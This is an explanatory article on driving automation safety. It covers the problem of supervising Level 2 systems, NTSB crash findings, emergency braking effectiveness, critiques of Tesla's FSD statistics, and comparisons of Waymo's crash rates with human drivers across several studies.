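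A humanoid driver would need to learn the same things about each car that a built-in system does, and also how to reach the wheel, how stiff the pedals are and where the indicator lever is. In return, it could change cars within minutes, which Waymo's system cannot do. Carmakers supply vehicles prepared for that system, and a factory in the Phoenix area adds the equipment, with capacity growing towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Being unable to change cars quickly hardly matters to a taxi company, but it does to a car dealer, or to a delivery firm that moves different borrowed vehicles every week.

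## Driver-assistance systems: when the car acts and a person must watch

Most cars that can steer themselves belong to private owners and work at Level 2, so a person has to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. This partial automation keeps most of the advantages of building the robot into the car. But it relies on a person to step in when the software fails, and people are bad at watching when they have little else to do, so it can be less safe than it looks.

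### Why it is hard to watch a car that drives well

When Google lent prototypes to its employees, many of them stopped watching the motorway. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had seen the same problem in the laboratory in the 1940s. He asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, and to report its rare jumps of two steps at once. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps. A driver using a Level 2 system on a motorway has a similar job.

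Drivers can become less careful as they get used to partial automation. In 2020, researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported on volunteers who drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

This means that better software does not always make a supervised car safer:

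crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver fails to correct

In an invented example, a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved system makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and corrects only 85 out of 100. The car now crashes about once every 67,000 miles, even though the system makes a tenth as many mistakes. With these numbers, the improved system reduces crashes only if the driver still corrects more than 90 mistakes out of 100.

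Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover during the experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes. Age made no consistent difference.

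A Level 2 car may give no alert because its software has not detected what it is about to hit. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers, so the average takeover time can look comfortable while a few people react far too late. They add that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over but not how well they then drove.

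The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. In San Antonio, the Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed both of their drivers.

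At 74.7 mph a car needs about 80 metres to stop under hard braking, plus another 33 metres for every second the driver takes to react. In both places the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stopped vehicles, although the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

Automation was only part of the cause. The driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking, and so had the Ford driver in Philadelphia, who was probably also using a phone. But NTSB (2026) concluded that both Ford drivers relied too much on the system. The one in San Antonio had been looking at the car's touchscreen.

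Ford's cars had a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. A brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without getting an alert. The system also failed to distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. The United States has no performance standards for these cameras, and the NTSB wants the government to set them.

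### Emergency braking reverses the roles

With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the car brakes on its own only when a collision is close. The driver stays busy and so has a reason to pay attention, while the computer does the long, dull job of watching for rare events.

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. Its 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, covers cars from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023, and police reports from 16 states. About 2.1 million of the vehicles had been in a type of crash that one of the features was meant to prevent.

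The researchers did not have the mileage of each car, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares crashes that a feature could prevent with "control" crashes that it could not, which stand in for the amount of driving. Being hit from behind is a typical control crash. In its simplest form the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (R₁ / C₁) / (R₀ / C₀)

where R is the number of preventable crashes and C the number of control crashes, for cars with the feature (1) and without it (0). If cars without emergency braking run into the car in front 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusts for differences between drivers, vehicles and conditions.

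| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction, all crashes studied | Reduction, moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning plus lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
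| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Ordinary emergency braking clearly reduces crashes, and the reduction rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller, and the estimates for the worst injuries are uncertain because there were few such crashes.

Insurance claims support the general finding. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 and found that claims fell further as Mazda bundled more crash-avoidance features, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026).

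Emergency braking did not save the people in the two BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB thinks that responding to a stationary car at night, while travelling at motorway speed, was probably beyond the Fords' braking systems. A recent federal standard covers such situations. Ford also let drivers switch off emergency braking, a proven safety feature, while BlueCruise was driving and they were likely to be less attentive.

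### Does continuous steering prevent crashes?

Partial automation might be expected to improve safety, because it keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than many people do and corrects the steering before the car reaches the lane line. But cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two systems.

HLDI (2019) reported that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, seemed to be preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses, but called for more research into how. In 2021, with more claims to study, HLDI found that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% less frequent for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking. Adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce them further, and BMW's partial automation system didn't add a significant benefit either.

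Claims data have a weakness here. They do not include the type of road, and a system for motorways cannot do much about the low-speed bumps that make up many claims. IIHS (2024) describes how its researcher Jessica Cicchino looked for a hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states, using only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. At first she seemed to find one:

| Nissan Rogues with | Front-to-rear crashes compared with Rogues without these features |
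|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Crashes in which the car left its lane were also 44% less common in Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, but the reduction was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. So something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference.

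Better headlights were one likely explanation for the gap in crash rates, which was widest in the dark. Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a better package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes, and partial automation made no significant difference on any kind of road.

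IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". The comparison fits the evidence on these models, which date from 2013 to 2019, but newer systems may do better. Neither IIHS nor HLDI knew whether drivers had switched the systems on. The PARTS results have the same limitation, though they also suggest that lane centring adds little, because the reductions with and without it are nearly the same.

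In 2024 IIHS rated how well partial automation systems guard against driver inattention. It rated eleven systems "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's cars have had two well-known Level 2 systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, and people use it mainly on motorways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights on city streets.

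Tesla has published crash statistics since 2018. In the third quarter of 2024 it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles on Autopilot, against one every 670,000 miles for American drivers in general, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024). The Autopilot miles were driven mostly on motorways, while the general figure covers every kind of road.

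The company's newer figures are more detailed. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives these numbers for North America:

| | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
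| Teslas driven by hand, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US drivers (Tesla's estimate) | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

Active safety features include emergency braking. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) looks eight times safer than the average American driver, but a Tesla driven by hand also looks 3.3 times safer than that average. FSD therefore looks about 2.4 times safer than driving a Tesla by hand.

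Tesla calls a collision "major" when an airbag or another one-time restraint deploys. It counts the collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. To calculate the American average, Tesla divides the total miles that all vehicles drove by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed a tow truck.

A car can need towing without its airbags going off, so the American total includes milder crashes than Tesla's. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made this objection in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They say Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. Tesla argues that the tow-away data are the closest match and that many American crashes go unreported to the police, which would make the average driver look safer than they are.

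The letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, has three other criticisms of the statistics:

- The average American car is much older than the average Tesla, and newer cars from many makers have modern safety features.
- Five seconds may be too short. NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds, because a driver may switch the system off just before a crash that it helped to cause.
- Tesla relies on data that the car transmits, and the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that sends it.

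Tesla also compares FSD with its own cars driven by hand, which it calls the most direct comparison. The objections about towing and the age of American cars don't apply here, but the five-second limit still matters. Lost data affect both groups of Teslas, so they distort the comparison only if records of FSD crashes are more or less likely to be missing than records of crashes in Teslas driven by hand.

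In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer Philip Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, richer and more careful than other Tesla owners, and may live in places with better roads. They can also choose when to use it. If they drive themselves in sun glare or on a confusing road, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand.

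Tesla's definition also leaves out many crashes with pedestrians. To count even as "minor", a collision must change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a 2,000 kg car travelling at 48 km/h hits an 80 kg person, the car loses only about 48 × 80 / 2,080 = 1.8 km/h. Even if the person dies, the collision doesn't appear in the figures unless a restraint fires.

### How the mix of roads changes the comparison

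Major collisions are much rarer on motorways, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic. People use FSD for a larger share of their motorway miles than of their city miles, so a simple comparison of collision rates is biased in its favour. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of figures the company compiled to win approval in Europe, is detailed enough to measure this bias. The Dutch vehicle authority helped audit the data, which cover North America from January to October 2025.

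| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main road | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busy urban street | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 major collisions in 24,990 million miles, or 0.507 per million miles. Cars using FSD had 382 in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million. On this basis, FSD looks 2.5 times safer (0.507 / 0.200).

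To remove the effect of the road mix, keep FSD's collision rate on each type of road but assume that its miles had the same shares as the manual ones:

(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) = 0.262

FSD's lead falls to 1.9 times (0.507 / 0.262) when only the roads change.

FSD still has a lower rate on every type of road, and the gaps are too large to be explained by chance. But the four categories are broad, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the route. All the FSD miles also come from cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, while the manual group includes older cars. These factors probably account for some of FSD's remaining advantage, but we can't tell how much from Tesla's figures.

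The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that city miles rose from 36% of FSD driving in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Miles per collision could therefore fall because people are using the same system on harder roads. The newsletter's title goes further than its evidence, because a rise in crashes over a year doesn't show how FSD compares with human drivers.

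### Fatal crashes in the federal reports

NHTSA also collects crash data under its Standing General Order of 2021. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*).

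The number of crashes Tesla reports each month has been rising, from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched the reports to local news and found that four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In one of them, a Tesla carrying a ride-hailing passenger turned left in front of a motorcycle in Maryland, killing its passenger and the two people on the motorcycle.

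More cases followed in the autumn. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths that an investigation had traced through federal filings.

"Engaged" means only that the system was on shortly before the crash. The driver or another road user may have caused it. The reports could help to settle this if the public could read them, but Tesla marks the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was inside the system's operational design domain as confidential business information. It has withheld the description in 99.9% of its reports, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

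Tesla's 85% share doesn't prove that its systems are more dangerous than others. Its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' customers do, as Lambert accepts. Tesla's cars also send back data that many others do not. The NTSB found, for example, that Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had gone off, so Ford could be slow to learn of a crash it had to report.

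NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so nobody can turn these counts into rates. Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to collect data on mileage, road type and operating conditions, and to explain why it lets Tesla withhold so much information.

### Recalls, investigations and a jury verdict

Regulators can order or request a fix for a specific dangerous behaviour without first proving that the system is worse than a human driver. They can do this even if the system's overall crash rate is good.

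Tesla had two such recalls in 2023 and made both through software updates. The first, in February, covered about 363,000 cars with FSD, which could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turning lane. The second, in December, covered about two million cars with Autopilot, nearly every Tesla on American roads. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla added more warnings, and in April 2024 the agency began investigating whether they were adequate.

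In October 2024 NHTSA also opened an inquiry into FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. A year later it began another, covering about 2.9 million cars, to examine whether FSD runs red lights, makes unsafe turns or reacts too slowly to changing conditions. The agency had identified more than fifty incidents, according to Collision Repair Mag. By April 2026 it was escalating its scrutiny of FSD after a series of crashes (Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026)). Koopman notes that NHTSA has also been looking into whether Tesla reports its severe crashes properly.

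In August 2025 a Florida jury considered who was to blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and that he alone was responsible.

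The jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. During the case, it came out that Tesla had received crash data it had said it didn't have. The verdict means that telling drivers to stay alert may not protect a carmaker if the jury thinks the company should have expected them to stop paying attention. It concerns one crash and an old version of Autopilot, so it isn't evidence of how often the system fails.

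### How much of the safety comes from the person

Tesla has some evidence that people supervise FSD well. On motorways, its cars recorded 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on, compared with 1.34 when people drove themselves. Only 2.5% of FSD's lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. But these figures depend on what the monitoring system can detect, and a driver daydreaming with open eyes may look attentive.

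The crash trend is more encouraging. FSD's major collisions per mile on busy urban streets fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025. Even if drivers became more careless as the software improved, this did not cancel the gain on those streets. The motorway rate rose by 17%, a change small enough to be chance.

FSD's crash record covers the software and the driver together and leaves out collisions that the driver prevented, so it does not give the crash rate of a Tesla with nobody watching. If drivers prevent half of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, the software alone would have one about every 2.65 million miles, which is better than Teslas driven by hand. If they prevent nine out of ten, it would have one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American driver. Tesla counts how often drivers take over, but in many of those cases there would have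 been no crash anyway, and no one can repeat the same journey without the driver to find out.

The failures of supervised cars are an equally poor guide to driverless ones. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia trusted a system designed to need their supervision. A Level 4 car must detect and avoid a stopped vehicle without help, and a company can measure how well it does this only by running the car with nobody ready to take over. Waymo has done so, and in July 2026 IIHS estimated that its cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

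## How often robotaxis crash compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers in the same cities, according to studies of police reports, airbag data and insurance claims. The studies differ on the size of the gap, mostly because they count different crashes and compare Waymo with different human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the 68% figure for Waymo alone, because other American robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage. There is still little evidence about deaths.

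All these studies compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Nobody has published a crash rate for a humanoid driver, so the figures cannot show how safely a humanoid running the same software would drive.

### Counting both sides in the same way

A comparison needs four numbers:

rate ratio = (robotaxi crashes / robotaxi miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

If the ratio is 0.32, the robotaxis crash 68% less often per mile.

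Human miles come from government traffic estimates, and robotaxi miles come from the companies. Waymo publishes its rider-only miles voluntarily.

Crash counts are hard to compare because companies and ordinary drivers follow different reporting rules. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every crash that causes any damage. For Level 4 cars, NHTSA's Standing General Order at first required reports of almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a minimum for property damage close to the one for police reports.

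A human driver usually has to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many drivers don't report even those, often to keep their insurance premiums from rising. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Robotaxi crash records are far more complete because a company that leaves out a crash risks penalties from NHTSA.

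Raw totals therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo deals with this by comparing only crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag. For injury crashes it also raises the human rate to allow for the ones that drivers never reported:

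adjusted human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

This makes the human rate 1.47 times higher. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers also need to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate is like the individual driver's rate, because it includes every crash involving one of the fleet's cars but only the miles those cars drove. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the robotaxis look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

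Towing is a poor measure of how bad a robotaxi crash was. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reviewed every operator's federal reports and found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators send a tow truck for any car that cannot start driving itself again, even if only a sensor is broken. Damage cannot explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was usually standing still when it was hit.

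As with Tesla's figures, the roads have to match too, because a taxi service goes where its customers are, often in city centres where crashes are more common. Waymo's researchers divide each city into small areas and weight the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive:

human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

The crash figures for human drivers exclude freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. The figures cannot be adjusted for time of day because the government publishes traffic only as a yearly average. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is probably too low for a taxi service that is busy in the evening.

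### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas by the end of June 2026. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) gives a total of 220 million to the end of March, which suggests that Waymo drove about 50 million of those miles from April to June.

Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers. Chance cannot explain the gap, but with only 3 crashes, its exact size is uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. Waymo's earlier updates reported reductions of 92% and then 94%.

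Less serious injuries are common enough to compare city by city:

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
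| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the reduction in each city depends mainly on the benchmark. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the overall human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

Airbag deployments are a useful check because they are automatic and leave little room for judgement. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less frequent, without any adjustment for unreported crashes. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less frequent.

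The reduction differs a great deal between types of crash. These are the injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
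| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Human drivers cause many junction crashes by running red lights or misjudging gaps, and many single-vehicle crashes by speeding, drinking or falling asleep. A computer that keeps to the speed limit and watches every direction at once avoids most of these crashes. It can do much less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind, and front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

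Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Their paper covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was again at junctions. The company posts its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) record changes in the data and methods and link to older versions.

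Jang's comparison supports the pattern without using mileage. It compares the share of crashes that belong to each type. Among driverless-car crashes in 2021 to 2024, the share involving a turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle was 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. The ranges come from using several definitions of a reportable crash.

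Jang used a language model to sort the reports, and it agreed with the coded federal data on crash type only about three times in four. The model put too many of the driverless cars' crashes in the single-vehicle group, so correcting these errors would strengthen the finding on single-vehicle crashes. The finding on turns is less secure because the federal data offer no direct way to check it.

### The insurance institute's study

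IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo's success, handled unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the human crashes that police had recorded, without scaling them up, and asked which robotaxi crashes people would also have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on the same crash, so the records covered 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of these incidents because there was no crash, the car was not on a public road, or a person was driving. They also removed two that had no usable description, which left 736.

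The three researchers then read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the door. They answered "yes" for every crash with an airbag deployment, and usually "no" when somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

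The result was 80 "yes" and 79 "maybe", and to be cautious they counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved a Waymo, and in 64 of those the Waymo had no human driver. They divided these by Waymo's published mileage for the period:

Waymo: 64 crashes / 50.0 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 crashed vehicles / 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles

The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's cars were also in 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers.

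Judging crashes from written accounts is subjective, and the companies write the accounts. The researchers checked their judgements against whether the federal report mentioned police involvement. It did for 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. The percentages rise in the expected order. They also suggest that, if anything, the researchers counted too many Waymo crashes, since nearly a third of the "yes" crashes had no sign of police involvement.

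On the other hand, Teoh and colleagues may have wrongly excluded some crashes because a company's account was vague. When Jang applied a similar rule with a language model, nearly 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment were classed as "not reportable" because the written account never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that particular mistake by using the airbag entry in the federal data.

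Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had made many such mistakes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles, 139 more than the researchers counted. To make up that difference, nearly half of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they put in the "no" group would have to be crashes that a person would have reported.

In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with two cases against about 22 expected at the human rate. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they did into human-driven vehicles, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, so there may be no difference.

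A common suspicion about robotaxis is that they brake so abruptly that people run into them. If this happened often, they would be rear-ended more than human drivers, but in these figures they are rear-ended less. Jang looks for the same problem by checking how often the automated car was already stationary when another vehicle hit it from behind, and finds nothing unusual. That test is weaker, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

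The results differ by city:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures for the city are among its best.

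### Two pictures of San Francisco

The San Francisco results are the hardest to interpret, because IIHS found a modest advantage there and Waymo claims its biggest. IIHS counted 25 crashes where it expected 38, and the plausible range for the reduction is 4% to 58%. Waymo says its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in the city.

Part of the gap comes from looking at different crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS has Waymo 76% below human drivers in San Francisco, though this rests on only five crashes. Most of the rest comes from the human drivers in the comparison. Multiplying Waymo's benchmark by 0.68 removes its allowance for unreported crashes, and the two sets of human figures can then stand side by side:

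| Area | IIHS: human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is good evidence that neither group made a serious mistake there. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three and a half times the IIHS rate.

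The likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, because the government publishes mileage in that form. Waymo's cars were driving roughly within San Francisco, which is dense and full of junctions. Waymo's benchmark also gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their area does not match Waymo's, and their comparison probably understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers in this city.

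Waymo's weighting by small areas depends on good estimates of how much people drive in each one, and errors in those estimates would affect the result. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers, so the company's headline figure depends heavily on the human crash rate used for that city. If that rate were as low as Phoenix's, the expected total would drop to about 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be 91% fewer.

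### Insurance claims

Crash rates include every crash, whoever caused it. Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because an insurer generally pays for damage to other people only when its own customer is at least partly liable.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. According to Human Progress, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower, although both injury claims were still open at the time.

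The researchers also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries (Waymo (2024)). This partly answers the objection that Waymo does better only because its cars are new. Insurance claims also help with the problem of unreported crashes, since people with damaged cars have good reason to claim even if nobody calls the police.

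Claims also have drawbacks. They can take years to settle, and the count depends partly on whether a company settles doubtful cases or fights them. Waymo staff helped write the study, but its results agree with those of IIHS, which used none of the same data on human drivers. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence than either alone.

### Empty cars and average drivers

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in driverless crashes were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

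Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 65.6% of those with human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28.1% of those with driverless cars. Counting only driverless cars with people on board, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8.

Empty cars have a smaller effect on the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 21 Waymo crashes that were not purely property damage, including seven in which the injury was unknown, for a rate 75% below the human rate on the same definition. If the 31 empty cars had been as likely as the occupied ones to end up in such a crash, there would have been about 29, and the reduction would be 66%. Waymo points out that airbags fire even in empty cars, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large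 as the reduction in injuries.

An empty robotaxi has no one on board who could be hurt in a crash, which benefits the public but is not a sign of better driving. The extra miles between passengers also add traffic that a private car would not. Waymo replies that it would need to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out its safety advantage, which it considers unrealistic.

Neither study covers freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes, which were 22% of the human total, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time. The cities also get very little snow. The comparison is rough even on ordinary streets, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Crashes on slow streets are usually milder, but these streets also usually have more junctions and pedestrians,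 so it is unclear whether the difference favours Waymo or human drivers.

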